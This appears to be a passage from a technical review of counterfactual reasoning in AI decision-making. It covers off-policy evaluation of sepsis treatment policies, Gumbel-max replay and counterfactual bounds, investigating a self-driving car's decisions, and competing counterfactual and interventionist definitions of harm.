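In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the zero-drug policy also beat the doctors in most of its estimates, and argued that the same bias towards healthier patients could explain the AI Clinician's success. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the zero-drug result came from discarding everyone who had received a drug. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's result, because the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also objected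 that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, and emphasised that their own system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

The reply shows that the AI Clinician does not simply recommend withholding treatment, but it does not rule out a subtler selection of patients who were likely to survive anyway. Komorowski and colleagues add that in more than two-thirds of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action over 5% of the time. This is reassuring for a single decision but not for a whole stay, because even if doctors had chosen the recommended action half the time, only one in 8,192 stays of 13 steps would match at every step.

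### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still report that learned policies outperform doctors, often by small margins. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) reports a score of −5.40 for its policy and −6.13 for the doctors, based on organ failure, where higher is better. It concludes that its policy leads to better decisions, but the standard errors are 2.10 and 1.82, much larger than the difference between the scores.

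Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report that their policy scores higher than the doctors on three estimators. Weighted importance sampling gives 9.18 for their policy and 8.60 for the doctors, while fitted Q evaluation gives 18.42 and 17.76. The two estimates for the doctors differ by a factor of about two, so a lead of less than 1 on either estimator is weak evidence that the policy is better.

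Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) were more open about such disagreements in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses, drew eight suggestions from it, and used a separate model of long-term outcomes to choose among them. The table gives the estimates for 500 patients; the true value must lie between −1 and 1.

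| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 |
| Numerical policy modelled on the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Language model that imitates doctors | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 | 0.685 |

The last policy beats the doctors on both measures, and the 95% interval for its doubly robust lead runs from 0.091 to 0.300. But the estimate for random doses is impossible, and the two methods lead to different conclusions about whether the numerical policy is better than the doctors. For the policy with selection, nearly half the per-step weights hit a cap that Pei and colleagues set to prevent extreme values. At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the lead shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that few patients effectively determine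 the estimates and that unmeasured factors may affect the results.

How researchers prepare the records also affects the results. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that steps of one or two hours gave better and more stable results overall than the usual four-hour steps. Grouping events into fixed periods can also reverse their apparent order. If a doctor raises a patient's insulin because of a high glucose reading in the same period, the reading can look like a result of the higher dose.

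Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured the consequences by running learned policies on 30 simulated diabetes patients and comparing the results with the estimates. When the records were grouped into two-hour or four-hour periods, fitted Q evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. With the original timings, the predictions were reasonably accurate. Frost and colleagues caution that the simulator, which is simpler than a real patient, may have exaggerated the effect. They also reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from existing records. Only three had tested a policy prospectively in people, and 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation.

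## Working out what would have happened in a single case

An average over many patients doesn't show whether one patient would have lived under a different treatment, and even a perfect experiment may not. Suppose a fair coin lands on success or failure before an agent chooses between action 0 and action 1. In one causal model, the outcome matches the coin whatever the agent does. In another, the outcome matches the coin under action 0 but is the opposite under action 1. Both models give a 50% success rate under either action, so no number of trials can distinguish them.

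The two models differ on single cases. Suppose the agent took action 1 and failed. In the model where the action makes no difference, the coin landed on failure, so action 0 would have failed too. In the model where action 1 reverses the coin, it landed on success, so action 0 would have succeeded. The probability that action 0 would have succeeded is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Researchers call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind cannot determine it.

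The data usually narrow the answer without settling it. Suppose trials show that 40% of patients die with treatment A and 20% with treatment B, and a patient has died after receiving A. Of every 100 patients, 40 would die with A and 20 with B, but the trials do not show how much these two groups overlap. If all 20 are among the 40, B would save half of the patients who die with A. If the groups do not overlap, perhaps because some people are allergic to A and others to B, B would save all of them. The probability that this patient would have lived with B is therefore between 50% and 100%.

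### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, an evaluator has to assume something about how chance produces outcomes. Oberst and Sontag proposed a structural causal model that works for any MDP with a finite number of states. It determines the next state as follows:

next state = the s′ with the largest value of log P(s′ | s, a) + g(s′)

Each g(s′) is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution. A computer can generate one by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log u). Likely states start with a higher score, but the noise sometimes gives an unlikely state the highest total, so that each state is selected with exactly its transition probability in the MDP. Programmers already used this "Gumbel-max trick" to draw random samples. Oberst and Sontag gave the noise a causal meaning by treating it as the part of the situation that would have been the same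 if the agent had acted differently.

Replaying a recorded episode under an alternative policy takes four steps:

1. For each step of the episode, draw many sets of noise values and keep those that would have produced the recorded next state.
2. Start from the episode's first state and let the alternative policy choose an action.
3. Add one of the retained sets of noise to the log probabilities for the current state and the new action. The state with the largest total comes next.
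4. Continue to the end of the episode, then repeat the replay with other retained noise to see how much the result varies.

The replay matches the record until the alternative policy takes a different action. After that, the retained noise still carries information about the particular case that a fresh simulation from the same starting state would lack.

The model's main attraction is a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and write pᵢ for its probability under the actual action and pᵢ′ for its probability under the alternative. Stability says that outcome j could not have occurred instead if

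pᵢ′ / pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′ / pⱼ

In other words, the outcome can change only to one whose probability the alternative action multiplies by a larger factor.

Oberst and Sontag motivate the stability condition with an example that has four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. Two causal models fit these probabilities equally well, but one implies that the alternative would have led to outcome 3 and the other implies outcome 4. Stability rules out the switch to outcome 3, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. It allows the switch to outcome 4, whose probability rises by a factor of 2.5.

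In the coin example, both ratios equal 1, so the only model that satisfies stability is the one in which the action makes no difference. For the patient who died after treatment A, the Gumbel-max model gives a 50% chance of survival with B, the lowest figure consistent with the trials. When there are only two outcomes, stability implies that the treatment with the higher survival rate never kills anyone whom the other would have saved. That is false if some patients are allergic only to the better treatment.

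### A simulated test with sepsis patients

Oberst and Sontag wanted to help experts find flaws in a learned policy by pointing them to the episodes worth reviewing. To illustrate this, they built a simple sepsis simulator with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation). A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and is discharged when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The reward is 1 for a discharge and −1 for a death. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

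The simulated doctors took a random alternative action 5% of the time and otherwise followed a nearly ideal policy that took everything into account, including diabetes. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients treated this way, for up to 20 steps each. They then removed glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated an MDP from what was left, and computed its best policy. Because the new policy was based on less information and limited data, it should have been worse than the doctors', and fresh simulations confirmed that it was.

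Yet all three estimates based on the records (weighted importance sampling, simulation with the learned MDP, and counterfactual replay) put the new policy ahead of the doctors. Replay could not have corrected an error in the learned MDP, because the average over all replayed episodes equals the expected reward in that MDP, whichever compatible causal model the evaluator assumes.

Replay has the advantage of breaking the average down by patient. Oberst and Sontag sorted the patients by what had happened to them (death, discharge or neither) and by the most common result of five replays. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died but the replays predicted survival under the new policy. An expert can check such a prediction against the patient's full chart. In their example, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays ended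 in a quick discharge. The learned MDP contained no glucose readings. Because glucose problems were fairly rare, it predicted discharge whenever the other three vital signs were normal and treatment stopped.

This shows how the method could reveal a flaw that averages hide, but it doesn't test whether doctors would find one, because Oberst and Sontag had planted the flaw and knew where to look. A reviewer would also need a chart that includes the missing variable. If nobody had measured glucose, the predicted recovery might have looked reasonable.

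### An assumption that data cannot test

The main objection to the Gumbel-max model is that it assumes stability, which no observation or experiment can confirm. Oberst and Sontag acknowledged this and left open whether other causal models also satisfy the condition. Later work found that some do. As *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) explains, the Gumbel-max model becomes the only choice if one assumes a Thurstone process, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. This replaces the stability assumption with an assumption about how outcomes are produced. Economists and psychologists use Thurstone processes to describe how people choose between products, but it is much less clear why a patient's response to a drug should work that way.

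*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021) accepts that the mechanism has to be chosen and proposes a measurable criterion for doing so. The method trains a broader family of models to minimise, for example, the variance of the estimated difference between two treatments. The resulting estimates vary less, but they can still be wrong about the individual case.

Stability can also permit odd results. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a system that moved from state 0 to state 1, when it could equally well have moved to state 2 or stayed in state 0. They ask where it would have gone from state 1, which normally leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The observed move seems to give no reason to favour either outcome, since both had been equally likely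 and neither occurred. Yet the Gumbel-max model changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65.

### Bounds over many causal models

Instead of choosing one causal model, one can calculate the highest and lowest answers that any compatible model could give. An earlier method searched over every possible rule for assigning a next state to each combination of state and action. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 10²⁰ such rules. Lally and colleagues proved that short formulas can replace this search for MDPs without hidden common causes.

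Let p be the probability of what actually happened, given the actual state and action, and q the probability of the outcome of interest under a different state or action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between these limits:

- lowest: max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p)
- highest: min(1, q / p)

For the patient who died after treatment A, p is 0.4 and q is 0.8, so the range is again 50% to 100%. In the coin example, both are 0.5 and the range is 0% to 100%, so the data don't narrow the answer for the single case at all. Li and Pearl had published equivalent limits in 2024.

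Ranges this wide can make a calculation over many steps useless, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions for their main results. One is stability, applied to the outcome that occurred. Under the other, counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the imagined case, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. In the example with three states, this restores the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. For the patient, it lowers the upper limit from 100% to 80%, the normal survival rate with treatment B.

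Monotonicity is no easier to test than stability. If nobody is allergic to both treatments, everyone who dies with A would have survived with B, and the upper limit of 80% is wrong. The main bounds are therefore guaranteed to hold only for causal models that fit the MDP and satisfy both assumptions. Lally and colleagues also give formulas that do not rely on these assumptions, for use when an expert judges them implausible.

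### Cautious policies

The bounds can also answer what an agent should have done in a recorded episode. Lally and colleagues calculate a range for every transition at every step, then work backwards from the end of the episode:

V(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over allowed probabilities of [r(s, a) + the expected value of V at step t + 1]

A cautious policy maximizes the expected reward it can guarantee. Suppose that repeating the recorded action would give a reward of 6, while an alternative would give 10 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The alternative's expected reward could be as low as 5 or as high as 8, so a cautious policy repeats the recorded action. Such policies often stay close to the record, because taking the same action in the same state at the same step must have the same result.

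Lally and colleagues compared cautious policies with policies based on the Gumbel-max model. The table gives the expected reward in the worst causal model that their assumptions allow, averaged over 100 recorded episodes, and the average width of the ranges. Each task uses a different reward scale.

| Task | Cautious policy | Gumbel-max policy | Width with both assumptions | Width with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
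| Grid, predictable moves | 346 | 304 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| Grid, unpredictable moves | −81.4 | −230 | 0.552 | 0.646 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85.4 | 0.138 | 0.140 |
| Frozen lake | 37.3 | 2.56 | 0.307 | 0.359 |
| Aircraft | −99.0 | −221 | 0.180 | 0.190 |

The cautious policies were certain to score best in this comparison because they maximise the quantity it measures. The figures still indicate how much worse the results could be if the wrong causal model were chosen. Caution can also lower the average reward. In one sepsis episode that had ended very badly, the Gumbel-max policy achieved a higher average reward than the cautious policy across a sample of causal models, though neither reliably improved on what had happened.

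The widths show that the two assumptions make little difference on average in these tasks, though they can fully determine the answer in a case like the coin. Building the ranges with the formulas was also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise.

### When the probabilities are uncertain too

These calculations require known transition probabilities. In their later paper, Lally and colleagues instead estimate a range for each probability from data, as designers of robust shields do. They then derive ranges for the counterfactual probabilities that hold for every MDP within the estimated ranges and every causal model that fits it. They still assume stability and monotonicity. If both assumptions hold and the estimated ranges contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

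An experiment on the predictable grid separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Lally and colleagues calculated limits on what a better policy would have earned in each of 100 recorded episodes, then averaged those limits. The policy's true expected reward was 333.

| Data used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 episodes | 228 | 392 |
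| 1,000,000 episodes | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data moved the limits towards those for exact probabilities, but even with exact probabilities a gap of 138 remained. That gap comes from not knowing the causal model, so more episodes could not close it.

With 100,000 episodes, the cautious policies performed almost as well in the worst case as those based on exact probabilities. On the frozen lake, for example, the cautious policies scored 34.6, those based on exact probabilities scored 34.7, and those based on the Gumbel-max model scored −4.8. The experiments assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but the method can also use a list inferred from data. The method doesn't yet handle hidden causes in the records.

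Lally and colleagues use the limits to find the smallest number of actions that would have had to change for the expected reward to reach a chosen threshold, even in the worst case. In one grid episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept the agent out of the fire in most replays, but it would never have reached the goal. Changing two would have brought it to the goal in over 60% of replays. The Gumbel-max model often gave too low a number, so someone relying on it could blame a failure on one decision when correcting that decision would not have been enough.

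This is close to asking which actions caused the failure. Under a common definition, a set of actions is an actual cause if changing those actions alone would have changed the outcome, and changing only some of them would not have. Applying the definition exactly requires the true equations and the noise in that episode. Lally and colleagues have neither, so they look for changes that would have improved the expected result in every model they allow.

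### Questioning the agent's program

Investigators may also want to know why an agent acted as it did. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Gumbel-max models to study responsibility among several agents, and assumes Gumbel noise in both the agents' choices and their environment. When an agent is a computer program, an investigator can run it again with different inputs instead of assuming how it makes its choices.

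Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, developed a tool called soid for this purpose. In their example, a self-driving car without right of way at a junction detected another car signalling a right turn and pulled out, but the other car went straight on and they crashed. The decision to pull out could reflect a reasonable mistake, indifference to the risk of a crash, or a program designed to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. The law would usually treat these very differently.

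An investigation starts from the car's log, which records the situation as the program perceived it. The investigator changes some details and asks either whether the program might have made a certain decision in at least one of the altered situations, or whether it would have made that decision in all of them. The tool translates all the paths the program could take into a logical formula, and a solver then finds an example or proves there is none. A single question can therefore cover a continuous range of positions, which no finite number of ordinary reruns could do.

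Judson and colleagues trained three versions of a car in a simulator with different rewards and questioned each about the same crash.

| Car | Main reward | Might it have waited if the other car had signalled differently? | Might it have waited if the other car's position could differ too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | Speed only | No | No |
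| Pathological | Crashes | No | Yes |

The answers distinguished the three cars. Only the standard car's decision depended on the signal. The pathological car would sometimes have waited, but only if the other car had been somewhere else. Questions about the signal took about 8 seconds each to answer, and those that included a range of positions took two to five minutes.

The investigator has to think of the right questions, since asking about the turn signal alone would not have distinguished the impatient car from the pathological one. Judson and colleagues treat a purpose as a description that fits the pattern of decisions, and do not claim that any of the cars has intentions in the human sense. They leave the courts to decide what follows for the company or person responsible for the car.

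The investigator can query the program without a model of traffic, because the tool keeps the surroundings fixed while the program decides. For the same reason, the tool can establish that the car would have waited, but not that waiting would have prevented the crash. Whether the crash would still have happened depends on the road and the other driver, which nobody can rerun, so the investigator would again have to make assumptions about the world or accept a range of answers.

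The tool also needs an accurate log and the same program that was running in the car. It currently assumes that the program always makes the same decision from the same inputs. Many language models do not, because they choose their words partly at random. If developers also logged the random numbers, an investigator could rerun the model with the original numbers instead of inferring them.

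## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

Under the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Richens and colleagues describe as the most widely accepted, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Harm in this sense depends on what would have happened in each individual case, so two actions with the same average results can do different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues turned this account into a quantity that an agent can weigh when choosing an action.

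### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% recover, but they say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after it would have survived untreated.

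In the model used to calculate the harm, each patient has three independent traits. Half the patients are robust enough to recover on their own, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have an unforeseeable, fatal allergy to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only for resistant patients who are not robust, and who would have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, including the robust half who would have survived untreated. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm compared with no treatment is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

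A trial would not reveal this difference, because it would show only that half of untreated patients survive and that a fifth of patients die with either treatment. Given these rates, the share of patients who die under treatment but would have lived untreated could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. With treatment 2, the share would be 0 if only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, and 0.2 if only robust patients had it. The figure of 0.1 follows from assuming that robustness and the allergy are independent.

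### Benefit minus harm

The general definition needs a utility function U for the person affected and a default action ā for comparison. Suppose the agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y. Write y* for the outcome the default action would have produced. The counterfactual harm is then:

h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)) | a, x, y]

The maximum excludes cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default, so one patient's gain cannot offset another's injury. Counterfactual benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

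The probabilities of the counterfactual outcome y* are computed by abduction, action and prediction in a structural causal model. A patient who died after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but the death is no evidence of whether the patient was robust enough to survive untreated. The chance of survival without treatment was therefore 50%, and the harm is 0.5. A fifth of patients given treatment 2 die this way, so the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

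Richens and colleagues prove that harm and benefit together account for the whole difference in expected utility:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[benefit] − E[harm]

The proof uses the fact that max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for any number z.

| Option | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Gain in survival over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

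A trial measures the net gain in the last column, but it cannot measure the benefit and harm separately. An agent that maximises expected utility does not need to know them separately, because adding the same amount to both leaves its objective unchanged.

### A price on harm

An agent can avoid harm by maximising a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. With a positive λ, it accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive harm aversion chooses treatment 1.

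If treatment 2 is the only one available, an agent with λ above 3 withholds it, because giving no treatment scores higher, at 0.5. Half the patients then die instead of a fifth. Supporters and critics of the measure disagree mainly about whether this is admirable restraint or a serious mistake.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the $10; depending on the size of the penalty, it either multiplies the investment by at least 1.6 or cancels it. Adding the $10 would leave Alice's exposure to the market unchanged, and the assistant's objective penalises that exposure even though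 the assistant did not cause it.

A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. It never cancels, and it takes the $10 if the harm penalty λ is above about 12. With a smaller λ, it multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. Penalising harm therefore prevents reckless gambles only if the penalty is large enough.

For a sequence of decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the harm from the reward at every step. In medicine, the default at each step could be the treatment that standard guidelines recommend for the patient's current state. Computing the harm requires an SCM of the whole MDP, so the result depends on the same untestable assumptions as a replay of a single episode.

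### Objectives based only on outcomes

Richens and colleagues argue that no factual objective avoids strictly harmful actions in every environment. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. A factual objective is the average of some score J(a, x, y), which depends on the action, the context and the actual outcome. Ordinary rewards and costs have this form, as do reward models learned from human feedback. A reward that scores deaths from treatment 2 lower than deaths from treatment 1 is also a factual objective, so it has the same limitation.

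Their theorem states that for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes respond to actions makes the objective favour, or at least permit, a strictly harmful action. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take the default action and two others, A and B. Assume that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of either of the others. The environment can then change so that all three have the same expected utility and uncertain outcomes.
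2. The harm of A depends on which people do badly under A and which do badly under the default. Changing how these groups overlap changes the harm without changing the probability of any outcome under any action.
3. There are therefore two environments with identical outcome probabilities, one in which A does more harm than B and one in which A does less. If A and B do not start out equally harmful, the proof mixes the more harmful action with the default until they are.
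4. To avoid strict harm, an objective must prefer B where A does more harm, and A where A does less.
5. A factual objective depends only on the outcome probabilities, so it ranks A and B the same way in both environments. In at least one of them, it fails.

Retraining in the new environment does not help, because the two environments produce the same data. A harm-penalised objective never permits a strictly harmful action if λ is positive and the agent's causal model is correct.

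The proof is sound for A and B, but it needs a condition that the theorem omits. An objective that rewards only the default action is factual, and it is never strictly harmful because the default does no harm compared with itself. An agent with this objective would be useless, but it is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The proof excludes it by restricting the agent to A, B and mixtures of the two. The result also shows only that a bad environment exists, and does not indicate that an agent is likely to meet one.

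An agent that maximises the person's own expected utility can cause strict harm only when two actions have exactly equal expected utility, because it would choose the less harmful action if that action's expected utility were even slightly higher. The theorem is a more serious problem for objectives meant to capture harm indirectly, because they can score the more harmful of two equally useful actions much higher.

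The most serious limitation is that a harm-averse agent needs information that the data do not contain. If no experiment can distinguish the two environments, an agent that learns its causal model from experiments cannot tell which action is more harmful. The agent succeeds only if someone supplies the right model. Avoiding harm in this sense requires counterfactual reasoning, but the theorem doesn't show that such reasoning is possible in practice.

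Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate causal model is unlikely to be available in complex domains. They suggest penalising the highest harm consistent with the data, which ensures that the agent never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its harm aversion permits. In their medical example, however, this maximum is 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent would again be indifferent between them. With λ above 1.5, it would refuse both, even though one of them harms nobody.

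### A lower dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues used a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, to see how harm aversion affects a realistic decision. The model comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials and predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The default was a dose of zero, so a patient suffered harm if their symptoms would have improved more without the drug.

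A dose of 19.3 mg a day gave the largest average improvement. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also report that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

That trade requires a smaller dose than 17.3 mg. The model's published parameters give the following values, in points on a symptom scale.

| Daily dose | Average improvement | Expected harm |
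|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 |

Lowering the dose to 17.3 mg cuts the expected harm by about 77% and the effect by about 1%. Cutting the harm by 90% requires a dose of about 16.3 mg. Even at the highest of these doses, the expected harm is only about one two-thousandth of the average improvement, which is why it takes such a large λ to change the dose. The study illustrates that harm can rise steeply near the most effective dose, but its figures are not evidence that the usual method of choosing a dose would do much harm here.

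The figures also depend on what the model's variation represents. The meta-analysis combined average differences between groups, so the variation may not describe how individual patients respond. Richens and colleagues also assume that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would be the same at every dose, so that part cancels out of the comparison.

### Harm and actual causes

Sometimes an action seems harmful although the person would have been no better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can.

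Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They use Halpern's technical definition of "caused". It is enough that the alternative would have led to the better outcome if certain other facts had stayed as they actually were, even if the outcome does not depend on the action in the ordinary sense. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If that fact stays fixed and the heart attack does not happen, he survives, so the heart attack harmed him.

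Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a path-specific version of their measure, which ignores effects along chosen causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The basic measure gives a harm of 0, since Bob would have lost the clubs either way. Ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve gives a harm of 1. Richens and colleagues regard the first number as the total harm and the second as the direct harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose which paths to ignore has considerable freedom to choose the verdict.

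The disagreement between the two definitions is harder to resolve in another of Richens and colleagues' cases. A soldier is drowning near his officer, and two enemy snipers are watching. The left-hand sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the right-hand sniper will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer does not attempt a rescue, and the right-hand sniper kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues assign no harm to the officer's decision, because the soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue. The definition of Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer did harm the soldier, because the left-hand sniper did not actually fire, and with that fact held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded.

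Richens and colleagues consider that verdict clearly wrong. It is at least a poor guide to action, because it means blaming the officer for failing to achieve something he could not have achieved. The cannonball case is equally awkward for the simple comparison. Being an actual cause of a bad outcome may be necessary for harm, as Richens and colleagues suggest, but not sufficient.

Beckers and colleagues add a condition for "strict" harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would actually have turned out worse. Their example is a self-driving car that is on course to hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, while its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob claims he could have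 swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the harm was strict.

Under Richens and colleagues' measure, the same dispute is about which default action to compare the car's action with. With utilities of 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision, the car caused no harm compared with doing nothing, but a harm of 0.5 compared with alerting Bob. Both approaches show what the parties disagree about, but neither settles who is right.

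The causal definition has practical drawbacks for an agent that has to choose between actions. Deciding whether harm occurred can require checking every alternative action and every combination of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases to involve few variables, but Richens and colleagues point out that even the drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. They also criticise a quantitative version of the causal definition because it compares each outcome with the best available alternative. In the example with two treatments, 16% of patients would die with treatment 1 but live with treatment 2, and another 16% would die with treatment 2 but live with treatment 1. By this measure, the treatments would again be equally harmful, although only treatment 2 kills patients who would have recovered untreated.

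### The interventionist objection

A more fundamental objection is that decisions should not depend on counterfactuals at all. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, define interventionist harm as a lower expected utility under treatment than without it, among patients with the same known characteristics:

E[U | treatment, known characteristics] < E[U | no treatment, known characteristics]

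A trial can measure both sides of the comparison. By this standard, neither of the treatments with an 80% recovery rate is harmful, and the two are equally good.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this definition may fit modern medical ethics better than the counterfactual one. Doctors meet their duty not to harm by following a standard of due care, and when trials show that two treatments are equally good on average, either can meet the standard. A doctor who prescribes one of them is not at fault just because some patients would have done better with the other.

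They also point out that if the outcome is death, pursuing counterfactual utilities will in general lead to more deaths. For example, when λ is above 3, the agent withholds treatment 2, which spares 10 of every 100 patients whom the treatment would have killed but lets 40 die whom it would have saved. A supporter can reply that a death caused by a doctor is morally worse than a death from disease, and mathematics can't refute that view. But a health service that adopted this view would have to defend 30 additional deaths in every 100 patients.

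The supporter also cannot identify the 10 patients, even afterwards. If an untreated patient recovers, nobody can tell whether the treatment would have killed them. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that nobody can check directly how well a policy has served counterfactual utilities, and that governments that rely on such utilities impose an unverifiable metaphysics on the public. They say they are not promoting either approach. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn are more critical, calling the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" in a critique that Sarvet and Stensrud quote.

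Supporters often appeal to the "but for" test that civil courts use. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that American malpractice law, as they read it, holds a doctor liable only when death was certain with the treatment and survival was certain without it. In that case, the outcomes with and without treatment can be paired in only one way, so ordinary probabilities settle the counterfactual question. This reading sets a standard of proof much stricter than the balance of probabilities, so it is a weak basis for claims about courts in general.

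Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who are among the main defenders of the counterfactual approach, stress that ordinary medical records can narrow the range a trial gives for the share of patients harmed by a treatment. Suppose a trial shows that 20% of patients die if everyone takes the treatment and 50% die if nobody does, while records show that only 5% die when patients choose for themselves. At least 15% of patients must then survive by their own choice but die if made to take the treatment. These patients chose to go without it, so it would have harmed them. The trial results alone are consistent with no patients being harmed. The calculation assumes that the trial and the records cover similar patients.

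Sarvet and Stensrud reply that an interventionist can use the same records. They prove that the records raise the lower limit on harm exactly when the average effect of the treatment has opposite signs among those who would choose it and those who would not. A doctor can therefore ask what the patient would choose and use the answer as one more known characteristic. In the example, following patients' choices keeps deaths at 5%, and nobody has to estimate how many people the treatment would harm.

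In 2023, Mueller and Pearl responded directly to Sarvet and Stensrud. According to *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025), Mueller and Pearl claimed that some notions of harm cannot be expressed in interventionist terms, and Sarvet and Stensrud answered that these notions have a clear interventionist formulation.

An interventionist can prefer treatment 1 by recording the cause of death and giving fatal allergic reactions a lower utility. That would capture some of what doctors care about, but half of the patients who die from the allergy would have died of the disease anyway. Only a counterfactual measure separates them from those who would have recovered without the treatment, and it requires an assumption about robustness and allergy that no trial can test.

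### Three treatments in a circle

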